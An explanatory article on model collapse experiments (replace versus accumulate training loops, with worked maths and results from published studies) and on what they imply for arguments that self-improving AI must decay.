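# What model collapse experiments imply for self-improving AI training loops

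## What is the argument that self-improving AI must decay?

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models over successive generations trained on the output of earlier models. Much of the interest in it comes from concern about training data gathered from the web, which includes more machine-written text as people publish more of it. Some critics of AI forecasts argue that if models get worse by learning from models, then an AI system that learns from itself cannot progress towards superhuman ability and will decay instead. Whether that follows depends on what the system does to improve itself.

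### Predicting data and sampling from the prediction

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the data its developers trained it on. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. To train it, developers adjust its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in the training text. To generate new text, a computer draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds the word to the text and repeats.

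A much smaller model has the same two steps. Suppose a language has only four words, and in a large collection of human writing "dog" makes up 50 percent of the words, "cat" 30 percent, "horse" 19 percent and "axolotl" 1 percent. A model of word frequencies is a table of these percentages. Training it means counting the words in the collection, and sampling from it means drawing words at random in those proportions. The human writing is real data, meaning data that no model in the loop produced. Physical measurements would also count. The sampled words are synthetic data.

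Developers commonly judge a model by its test loss, which is its average prediction error on real data it wasn't trained on. The usual error for a single word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. The error is 1 bit for "dog" and 6.6 bits for "axolotl", which the model gave a much lower probability. The average, weighted by how often each word appears, is 1.54 bits, the lowest any model of this language can achieve. This is also the entropy of the real distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how varied a distribution is. A language with four equally common words would have an entropy of 2 bits, and a language with one word would have an entropy of zero.

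"Axolotl" is in the tail of the distribution, among the rare cases, where copying goes wrong first. If the first model gives it a probability of 1 percent and a second model is trained only on 100 words sampled from the first, the chance that "axolotl" is missing from those words is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If it is missing, the second model gives it a probability of zero and can never produce it, and neither can any later model that learns only from that output. If the sample instead contains too many axolotls, a later sample can correct the error. Each round of training a model and sampling new data from it is called a generation. Over enough generations, chance removes the other words too, until only one is left and the entropy is zero.

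Language models almost never assign a word zero probability, so the damage is a matter of degree, and how bad it looks depends on the measure. A claim that a model has degraded therefore means little unless it specifies what was measured. Suppose a model gives "axolotl" a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100, and keeps the other words in proportion. The word will almost never appear in the model's output, but the test loss will rise by only about 0.05 bits, or 3 percent.

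### Good's intelligence explosion

The sceptics attack a prediction by the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement.

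In Good's argument, machines improve by designing better machines, and no step involves a machine imitating its own output. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, and said a machine could also improve itself by acquiring new equipment. But he was aware of the general form of the axolotl problem, because he listed estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred among the main difficulties of retrieving information statistically.

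### The sceptical argument in premises

To predict decay from Good's idea, the sceptic needs an account of how present-day systems would improve themselves, and bases it on how developers train language models.

1. Human text is finite.
2. Further training must therefore use the output of models.
3. Training on model output degrades models.
4. So a system that improves itself by training decays.

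Versions of this argument circulated widely in 2026. The bluntest came in January, when the computer scientist Hector Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) called training on self-generated data "a pathway to self-destruction" and offered proofs that a loop degenerates as its supply of outside information falls to zero. On 29 April, Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, brought his paper to a popular readership with *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, whose writer expected model collapse instead of superintelligence. Academic surveys make the argument in more restrained terms. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, call model collapse the "primary theoretical hurdle" to recursive self-improvement, but list ways around it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents collapse as a bottleneck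 that would hold back even a system that understood itself perfectly, because the loss of entropy happens in the training data and not in the system's design.

The premise that human text is finite is the least disputed of the four lines. Enthusiasts for self-improvement start from a similar premise. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give the scarcity and cost of good human data as a reason to have models produce their own. Some sceptics make a related but stronger claim. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, assert that making a model smarter takes another training run with new, human-curated data. They do not mention model collapse, and their claim does not depend on it. If they are right, a system cut off from people stops improving whether or not its own output harms it.

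The next step, that a model must train on its own output once human text runs out, assumes that no other source of data is available. Yang and colleagues sort the data a model can gather into three sources: existing collections such as web archives, interaction with an environment, and generation from the model itself. An environment can be a simulator, or a computer that runs the model's code and returns an error message the model did not write. Environments can still supply data after human text runs out, so the sceptic has to show either that such data are too scarce to matter or that they count as model output.

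People who claim that model output degrades models usually cite experiments by Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024), published in *Nature*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* reports that indiscriminate training on generated content makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. Sceptics tend to leave out the paper's word "indiscriminate". When it is included, their conclusion applies only to systems that train indiscriminately on their own output.

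Even if every premise holds, a developer who keeps old models and tests new ones faces a stall, which is milder than decay. One reader who commented on the Hackaday article pointed out that a trained model is a fixed set of numbers, so if a training run makes the next model worse, developers delete it and go back to the previous one. Another replied that a model nobody retrains stagnates. A stall would still prevent an intelligence explosion, which is what the sceptic needs to show in the dispute with Good.

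Zenil's own version is more careful than its slogan. He observes that strong versions of the singularity story describe systems that need less and less human or environmental input, and he infers that the share of outside signal in their training falls towards zero. This argument does not require human text to run out. Outside signal is information whose correctness does not depend on the model in the loop, such as fresh real data, a measurement or a test result. A closed loop is one that receives no outside signal after it starts. A verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or ranks a model's outputs, and Zenil counts outputs validated by an external verifier as outside signal, along with simulator results. His argument therefore depends largely on whether a system that has stopped needing people has also stopped receiving outside signal. A system can still receive outside signal without people,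 since a computer can run a model's programs against a set of tests unattended.

### Four loops behind one phrase

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that "self-improvement" refers to more than one thing. They also say that whether loops on self-generated data improve or degrade is the most contested empirical question in the field. People misunderstand each other partly because the term covers at least four procedures, all of which a single developer can run at once, and the sceptical argument applies to each at a different point.

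**Imitating unfiltered output.** A model generates text, a successor trains to predict that text, and the process repeats with no check on the text. The four-word language example worked this way, and the premise that model output degrades models fits this case. The weaker claim is that developers *must* train this way. Human text is finite, so the supply stops growing, but developers can keep using the text they have already collected alongside synthetic text. A single round of self-imitation is not always harmful either. Chen and colleagues cite a method that improves a model's programming by sampling from it, with the least likely words excluded, and then training it on the samples without a verifier. They add that nobody yet knows where such gains stop.

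In some training loops, a model makes many attempts at a problem and trains only on those that pass a verifier's check. In STaR, an early example, the model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers and trains on the reasoning that led to the right answer. Say a model gets a certain kind of problem right 20 times in 100. Without a check, its successor would train on all 100 solutions, 80 of them wrong, while a perfect check would leave only the 20 with the right answer. Those 20 are still synthetic data, but selecting them adds information that the model did not supply. This gives a reason to doubt the premise that training on model output degrades models, though how strong a reason depends on the verifier. A check on final answers also passes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training set.

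In reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, an automatic test scores each attempt, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. If two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem succeed, the six failures also shape the next version, whereas a filter would discard them. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the intelligence-explosion story, credits this method with many of the recent gains in programming and mathematics, but doubts that skill at checkable tasks brings the other abilities that self-improvement would require.

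Reinforcement learning casts doubt on the argument's inference that a model short of human text will also be short of anything to learn from. Chen and colleagues describe two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that use no human-written tasks. In each, a model sets problems near the limit of what it can solve, attempts them, and gets better at both setting and solving them. The language models they start from did learn from human text. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say whether a model "degrades". Training that concentrates probability on successful answers may well lower a model's entropy while its scores rise, and someone who measures only entropy would report a decline.

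**AI research that yields better training methods.** In this loop, an AI system proposes a change to the training code, the hardware or the model's design, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the measurements improve. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that Chen and colleagues treat as the clearest existing case, found faster routines for multiplying matrices, better scheduling for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Google then used such results in the infrastructure on which it builds AI. Of the four loops, this is by far the nearest to Good's. It casts doubt on the final step of the sceptical argument, which assumes that a self-improving system trains on its own output. A successor built with a better method could train on the same human text as its predecessor and on none of the predecessor's output.

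Sceptics also object to this loop for a different reason. Writing on 17 November 2026, Salvaggio compared a sealed recursive system to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This resembles model collapse, but he expects the narrowing to occur in the agents' choice of tasks, since many agents are copies of one model with the same training. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could build the experimental setups but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. As evidence on the other side, Salvaggio reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as had earlier taken about two, with AI help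 in writing code accounting for 80 percent of the speed-up. METR attached substantial uncertainty to that figure. Experiments on models copying their own text cannot settle this dispute over whether AI agents can choose good experiments.

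## What did the first collapse experiments show?

The experiments that made model collapse famous tested loops in which models imitate unfiltered model output. Most used a replace loop, the harshest kind, in which each new model trains only on the previous model's output and none of the real data. A replace loop does damage even without a neural network, so the mechanism is easiest to see in a program that only counts.

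### Losing rare events by chance

In the earlier example, a sample of 100 words had a 37 percent chance of missing "axolotl", and once the word was missed, no later generation could recover it. A bigger sample would be less likely to miss "axolotl" but could still miss rarer words. A word with a probability of 0.001 has the same 37 percent chance of being missed in a sample of 1,000, as does a one-in-a-million word in a sample of a million.

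The risk builds up over generations, and Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally worked out how fast in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024). They proved that a word which occurred λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k generations, so its expected lifetime depends roughly on how often people used it. A sharper version of their bound gives a word that occurred once about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten generations. A word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to last ten generations and has about an 86 percent chance of lasting a hundred.

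A word's expected frequency in the next generation equals its current frequency, so the process doesn't inherently favour common words. Every run still ends with a single word, and Shumailov, Gal and colleagues point out that each word's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. In the four-word language, half of all runs would end with only "dog" and one in a hundred with only "axolotl". The average over many runs would still match the original percentages, even though every run had lost three of its four words.

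### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

For continuous data such as heights, the standard toy model is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The mean, which is its centre, and the standard deviation, which measures its width, together describe the curve. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Each round of the loop draws n numbers from the curve, calculates their mean and standard deviation, and uses those values to define the curve for the next round.

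The width shrinks in a typical run, even though each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. A rise of 50 percent followed by a fall of 50 percent, for example, leaves 75 percent of the original. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically falls by about 1 percent per round, and the standard deviation drops to a tenth of its starting value after roughly 450 generations. Some runs take longer, but Suresh and colleagues proved that the drop happens by about generation 1,840 with at least 90 percent probability. The time grows in proportion to the sample size, so with a million samples per generation the same guarantee needs about 18 million generations.

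Meanwhile, the mean drifts randomly from one generation to the next. Its typical step is the current standard deviation divided by the square root of n, which is 0.1 at the start if the standard deviation is 1 and n is 100. Later generations never see the original data, so nothing corrects the drift. As the standard deviation shrinks, the steps get smaller, and the mean settles away from its original value. When Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 such runs, the standard deviation fell toward zero in all of them and the means settled at different values.

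It is easy to confuse the two effects. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit, and a reader might assume that the vanishing variance causes the growing distance. It doesn't. Their distance, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, is for two bell curves the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, show that the growth comes entirely from the wandering mean. (They write that the width term goes to zero. In fact it approaches a constant, but a constant can't produce unlimited growth either.)

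Only the average distance grows without limit. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved that within any single run the distance settles at a finite value, with probability one. The average keeps growing because of increasingly rare runs in which the curve first happened to widen and its mean then moved far away. Ott also proved that the variance does not shrink to zero if the number of samples rises fast enough from one generation to the next, for example as the square of the generation number.

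### Early collapse, late collapse and three kinds of error

Shumailov, Gal and colleagues distinguish early collapse from late collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, which in a language would include rare words such as "axolotl". In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

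They attribute both to three kinds of error, which compound over generations. The main one is sampling error, which would disappear with infinitely many samples. The second is limited expressiveness, which means that a model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. On its own, this adds error only in the first generation, because every later model can represent what the first one produced. The third is imperfect training. The procedure that adjusts a network's numbers has biases that persist even with unlimited data and a network that could in principle fit the data perfectly. *The Curse of Recursion*, the 2023 preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, named only two sources and did not separate imperfect training from limited expressiveness. The distinction matters for large models because collecting more samples reduces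 only the sampling error.

*Author Correction*, published by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues in March 2025, fixed a minor error in the *Nature* paper and changed no results. The paper's theory lets each new dataset mix the newest model's output, the previous dataset and the original data. A wrong symbol set the share of the newest model's output to zero. The text should have set the other two shares to zero, which gives the replace loop.

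### A small language model trained on its own text

In the main experiment, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues started with OPT-125M, a small, already trained language model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text about two million word fragments long. The fine-tuned model then wrote a synthetic version of the collection by producing the next 64 fragments after each block of 64. The next generation trained on that version, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

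The experiments measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the test loss in bits. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely fragments of text. OPT-125M's perplexity on real wikitext2 text fell from 115 to 34 after fine-tuning on the real training text.

With no original data in later rounds, the models got worse, "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This may mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Since the best model scored 34, later generations would then have scored between 54 and 62, which roughly fits the graph in the preprint. It can't mean a rise from 20 to 28, because no model scored below 34. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, gives the ninth generation's score as 53, based on that graph. When a random 10 percent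 of the original data went into every round, the authors found "only minor degradation", and the same summary gives the ninth generation's score as 37.

Perplexity rose 56 percent, from 34 to 53, but test loss rose only 13 percent, from 5.1 bits to 5.7. The ninth generation's perplexity was still well below the 115 that OPT-125M scored before training on wikitext2. The researchers conclude that the models can still learn some of the task from generated data.

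Later models produced a growing share of sequences to which the first fine-tuned model assigned high probability, but also a growing minority that the first model would practically never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails.

Several features of the design make the result hard to interpret. The models generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end, instead of sampling at random. This makes the text more predictable than the model's own distribution from the first generation. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), a larger model using a 16-way beam search fell into repetition in about 29 percent of its outputs, with no training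 loop involved. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues tested whether repetition explained their result by penalising repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. But adding a penalty to a beam search pushes the model towards second-best continuations and doesn't restore random sampling, so the test doesn't show how much of the damage the beam search caused.

The condition with "no original data" still used real data in two ways. The authors describe prompting the models with blocks of the original human-written text to produce each generation's synthetic data. They also used real validation text to pick the best-performing model as the base for later generations, which probably made the decline milder, as they acknowledge. The models that kept 10 percent of the original data also trained for ten passes over their data instead of five, so the real data may not fully explain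 their smaller decline.

The choice of text may matter too. In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), models fine-tuned in a loop became more predictable on all three text collections tested, most of all on Wikitext. After five rounds on Wikitext, the model gave its most likely next token a probability above 0.9 for more than half of the test prompts, whereas on scientific abstracts it did so for fewer than half even after ten rounds. Researchers have still kept the original setup as a standard. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) again combines OPT-125M, wikitext2 and a five-way beam search.

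Fine-tuning is also a milder test than training from scratch, because every model starts with what it learned from an earlier, much larger body of text. In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues said that fine-tuned models show only early signs of collapse. They did not train language models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions. They demonstrated late collapse in much simpler systems. A model of two overlapping bell curves, resampled a thousand points at a time, had lost the shape of the data by generation 50 and shrunk almost to a point by generation 2,000. By generation 20, a small image model trained on handwritten digits produced blurs that looked like all the digits mixed together.

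### Image models and the pull towards typical output

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image models from scratch. (MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease.) Their main models were StyleGAN2, trained on photographs of faces, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, trained on handwritten digits. They measured quality (how realistic the generated images are) separately from diversity (how much of the variety in the real images the model covers). They also used a measure of distance from the real data that combines the two.

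They compared three loops:

- **Fully synthetic.** After the first generation, models train only on the output of earlier models. The distance from the real data grew in every case. In the face images a faint cross-hatched pattern became stronger with each generation, and the damage was plain within five.
- **Fixed real data plus synthetic data.** Every generation trains on the same original images as well as on model output. Quality and diversity still fell, but more slowly.
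- **Fresh real data each round.** New real images join the synthetic ones in every generation. With enough of them the decline stopped, at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

Their most useful addition was sampling bias. People who generate images usually prefer typical, good-looking ones, and most generators have a setting that produces more of these but reduces variety. Without this setting, the fully synthetic loop lost both quality and diversity, and the digits were illegible by generation 10. Using the setting maintained or improved quality, but diversity fell faster. The digits stayed readable, so individual images showed no problem, but the model came to draw nearly the same ten figures over and over.

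This effect is strong for the bell curve. If each generation samples from a curve with 70 percent of the fitted variance, the variance falls to about 1 percent of its starting value in 13 generations, however large the samples are. Without the bias, and with 100 samples per generation, the same fall takes about 450 generations. Alemohammad and colleagues describe the experiments of Shumailov's group as free of sampling bias. That is true of the bell curve experiments, but beam search strongly biased the samples in the OPT-125M experiment towards typical text.

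### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether any of these systems "collapsed" depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions in use, sometimes several in one paper. They group the definitions into three families: the test loss gets worse, the distribution changes shape, or extra data become less valuable. The table applies all eight definitions to the OPT-125M experiment with no original data.

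| Family | Collapse means that | Did OPT-125M collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | it rises catastrophically | Depends on what counts as catastrophic |
| Test loss | it rises at all | Yes |
| Test loss | it grows without limit | No sign of it in nine generations |
| Shape | variety shrinks towards zero | Output narrowed, but far from zero |
| Shape | whole clusters of real data vanish or merge | No, according to Schaeffer and colleagues |
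| Shape | rare real data vanish | Disputed |
| Shape | output appears that real data would not contain | Yes |
| Value of data | loss falls with more data at a different rate than before | Not tested |

Schaeffer and colleagues' least convincing verdict is that OPT-125M did not collapse in the sense of losing its tails. They cite the fact that later models produce more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but a thinning tail would also have this effect. Settling the question would require measuring the loss on rare real text separately, and the experiment's reported results include only averages.

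Schaeffer and colleagues also interpret the perplexity graph differently from the *Nature* paper. They describe perplexity as rising, then falling back and levelling off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's 34, or between about 38 and 51. The *Nature* text does not mention a plateau, and the performance loss it gives, 20 to 28 points, would put perplexity 59 to 82 percent above the start. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have combined the two conditions, taking the lower figure from the runs that kept 10 percent of the original data. If so, their upper figure is close to the 53 given in the DeepLearning.AI summary, which is based on the same graph, but below the range in the *Nature* text. The graph may well flatten, but nine generations are too few to show whether perplexity would stay level or keep rising.

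In the face-image loop with fixed real data, the distance between the generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the models had become worse. Other researchers concluded from the same graph that the models had avoided collapse, because the decline had stopped.

### How long total collapse takes

Schaeffer and colleagues state that, in the counting loop, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. From this and a figure of about a quadrillion fragments of public text, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun.

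The formula is right when there are two possible outcomes. Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which variants of a gene spread or die out by chance in a population of fixed size. Baxter, Blythe and McKane trace its study to the 1920s in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*. For two variants, the average time until one takes over is twice the population size times the entropy, measured with natural logarithms. A 2019 ecology paper, *Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence*, tested this by simulating a population of 128 and found an average of 175 generations, compared with a predicted 177.

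With many outcomes, the entropy factor overstates the time to total collapse. Every word in a sample is a copy of a word in the previous sample, so each has a line of ancestors. Any two lines meet in a given generation with probability 1/n, and a standard calculation shows that all n lines meet in a single ancestor after about 2n generations on average. The whole sample then consists of copies of one word, however many words the language started with. A loop with 1,000 equally common words and 1,000 samples per generation should therefore collapse completely in about 2,000 generations. The two-outcome formula, extended to this case, would give almost 14,000. Suresh and colleagues also estimate that total collapse takes on the order of n generations.

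The correction doesn't change the practical conclusion about total collapse, because two quadrillion generations is still too many to be a threat. But rare words disappear much sooner. Most words that occur once in the data are lost within ten generations, whatever the sample size.

The OPT-125M models also declined much faster than the count of two million fragments alone would suggest. One possible reason is that a language model has to learn the probability of each word in its context, and almost every long context is rare. Another is the beam search, whose bias does not shrink as the sample size grows. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so it is a poor guide to how fast a larger model with random sampling would decline.

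### What the designs assume

A replace loop assumes that developers delete their data after each round. Schaeffer and colleagues object that existing web data remain available after a model is trained, and that the leading companies already hold large collections of text from before machine writing became common. Later studies found that the test loss stays bounded when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data.

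The experiments also held the amount of data constant, while real training sets have grown. Meta trained its first Llama language model on 1.4 trillion fragments of text, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. This growth reduces sampling error, as Ott's result for the bell curve shows. Developers also filter their data, whereas the models in these experiments trained on their predecessors' unfiltered output. And each generation used the same kind of model as the last, so no improvement in design could offset the damage.

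However, the share of real data in what developers can collect is falling, and Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unclear whether that share will approach zero. They expect future models to lose some rare real data but do not know how much or how quickly. They regard this loss as a more serious danger than a general breakdown.

The critics' argument is about companies that train on the web, and they allow that other settings may differ. Old data tends to stay on the internet, but that doesn't protect a system designed to train on its own output. Its developers could build it to replace the earlier data with new output each round, so the old data would remain only if they chose to keep it.

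## Why does collapse largely disappear when old data are kept?

A replace loop loses a rare word for good as soon as one sample misses it. An accumulate loop can recover the word, because each generation trains on the real data together with all the output of earlier models. Suppose the original sample of 100 words contains "axolotl" once. If the second sample of 100 words misses it, the pool still has one "axolotl" among 200 words. The next model gives the word a probability of 0.5 percent, so it may well turn up again.

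Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier experiments had found collapse because researchers had discarded old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they tested this on text, molecules and photographs of faces, either replacing old data with new data or accumulating both. The results supported their suspicion, with a partial exception for the faces.

### Language models trained from scratch

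The language experiments used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and three Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. The first models trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories totaling about 470 million tokens (word fragments) and simple enough for very small models to imitate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, but the stories count as real data here because neither model was part of the loop. Each trained model generated a new collection of the same size. A new model was then trained from scratch, making one pass over either the newest collection alone or all the collections so far, including the original.

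The table shows the test loss on the original kind of story. The losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| The same, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
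| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Every model got worse when synthetic data replaced the old data, and slightly better when synthetic data were added to the old data. By the eighth generation of replacement, the largest Llama model was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

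Low-temperature sampling favours the most likely words, much as beam search does. With this sampling, perplexity rose from 6 for the first model to about 19,000 for the tenth when each generation's data replaced the old data. The same sampling did almost no harm in four generations when new data were added to the old.

The accumulate models also had more text to train on, which could have explained their advantage, so the researchers ran a control in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only the newest model's output. In this control, the GPT-2 model's loss in the fourth generation was 2.18. The extra text therefore accounted for about a third of the accumulate models' advantage over the replace models, and keeping the old data accounted for the rest.

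The falling loss under accumulate is not evidence that the models learned anything from their own output. The first-generation models had not trained for long enough, and more training on the real stories lowered the loss further than adding synthetic ones did. With a fifth of the data, one pass over the real stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three synthetic collections brought it down to 2.28, while three passes over the same real stories, with no synthetic data, gave 1.99. The tabulated accumulate losses also stop at the fourth generation, which is too early to rule out a slow rise later.

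### Molecules and faces

The molecule experiment used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, and started from 40,000 shapes. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly level under accumulate. Under replace, it jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then rose little, whereas the language models got steadily worse.

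For the faces, the researchers trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs. These networks learn to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. They can then generate new images from random numbers. When each generation's synthetic images replaced the earlier data, the error rose quickly until the models could generate only one face.

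When old data were kept, the autoencoders' error still rose, though much more slowly. The generated faces kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but lost glasses and accessories. The models could still reconstruct those details when the researchers gave them real photographs of people in glasses or hats, so they had kept the ability to represent rare features but had mostly stopped generating them.

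The paper's abstract lists the models trained on faces as avoiding collapse, but the section on them reports only that collapse slowed. These models did collapse under the strictest of the eight definitions in use, which counts any rise in test loss as collapse.

### Why the error stays bounded

Linear regression is simple enough that we can work out exactly why old data help. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe solved the replace loop for linear regression in *Model Collapse Demystified*, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the calculation to the accumulate loop.

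A linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each of d inputs by a weight and adding the results. Call the true weights w\*. Every observed answer also contains random noise with variance s². The developers fit the weights to T examples by least squares, and because of the noise the fitted weights miss the true ones by some error e₁, which is zero on average:

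ŵ₁ = w\* + e₁

On new data, this miss causes an expected squared error of

c = s²d / (T − d − 1)

beyond the noise that no model can predict. With a noise variance of 1, ten inputs and 111 examples, c is 0.1. In every later round, the current model supplies new answers for the same T sets of inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance.

Under replace, the second model fits answers that come from ŵ₁, so it misses ŵ₁ by a new error e₂. Its weights are w\* + e₁ + e₂, and the weights after n rounds are w\* + e₁ + … + eₙ. The errors are uncorrelated and average zero, so their expected squares add up to c × n, which grows without limit.

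Under accumulate, the second model fits the real answers and the first synthetic answers together. Both batches have the same inputs, so the best fit to the pool is the average of the best fits to each batch. The real batch alone gives ŵ₁ and the synthetic batch gives ŵ₁ + e₂, so the average is ŵ₁ + e₂/2. In the third round, the two older batches together give ŵ₂, the new one gives ŵ₂ + e₃, and the new one makes up a third of the pool. The result is ŵ₂ + e₃/3. Continuing in this way gives

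ŵₙ = w\* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

and squaring turns each 1/i into 1/i², so the expected error is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds there are.

The same method applies to the control with growing, purely synthetic data. In round i, the model trains on T × i answers, all from its predecessor. The larger sample cuts the new error to c/i, but the earlier errors are not reduced. The total error after n rounds is c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly, like the logarithm of n, but without limit.

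With c = 0.1, the expected errors are:

| Rounds | Replace | Growing synthetic data | Accumulate | Real share of the accumulate pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.01% |

In the last two columns, the real share of the pool falls as 1/n, towards zero, yet the error hardly changes after the tenth round. The early data never leave the pool, and each new batch is only 1/n of it, so the pool dilutes the new noise. The synthetic batches also carry, with some noise, what the first model learned from the real data, so the real data have far more influence than their share of the pool suggests.

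Synthetic data still doesn't help in the regression. With the real batch alone, the error would stay at 0.10, and the synthetic rounds raise it by as much as 64 percent. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains that samples from a fitted model can never contain more information than the real samples used to fit it.

A loop that keeps no old data can also bound its error, but only by generating far more data each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives how fast the data must grow for many kinds of estimation, and Ott's result for the bell curve is of the same type. In the regression, growth in proportion to the round number is not quite enough, as the control shows. If round i uses T × i² samples, the total error has the same limit as accumulate, 1.645c, but the hundredth model would need 10,000T samples, compared with 100T in the accumulate pool.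 *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) rejects this remedy as impractical over many rounds.

### How general the bound is

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the 1.645 limit for linear regression also applies to a large family of standard statistical models, including the bell curve, the Poisson distribution for counts, and logistic regression, which predicts categories. The proof covers most common ways of fitting these models, provided that the samples are large. For all of them, the variance of the estimates after n rounds is n times its first value under replace, and at most 1.645 times that value under accumulate.

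After any number of rounds, a loop that keeps old data and adds new data does at least as well as a model trained once on 61 percent of the real data. A loop that replaces its data each round does only as well, after 100 rounds, as a model trained once on 1 percent of the real data.

The same constant appears in a theorem about the refitted bell curve in *Collapse or Thrive?* by Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024). Under accumulate with 100 samples per generation, the expected squared error of the mean settles at 1.64 times its value after the first fit, and the expected variance settles at 98.4 percent of the original instead of shrinking to zero. Kazdan and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning test on language models much larger than OPT-125M, using Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion adjustable numbers and about 12,500 instruction-following examples per round. Over ten rounds,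 the models again collapsed under replace but not under accumulate.

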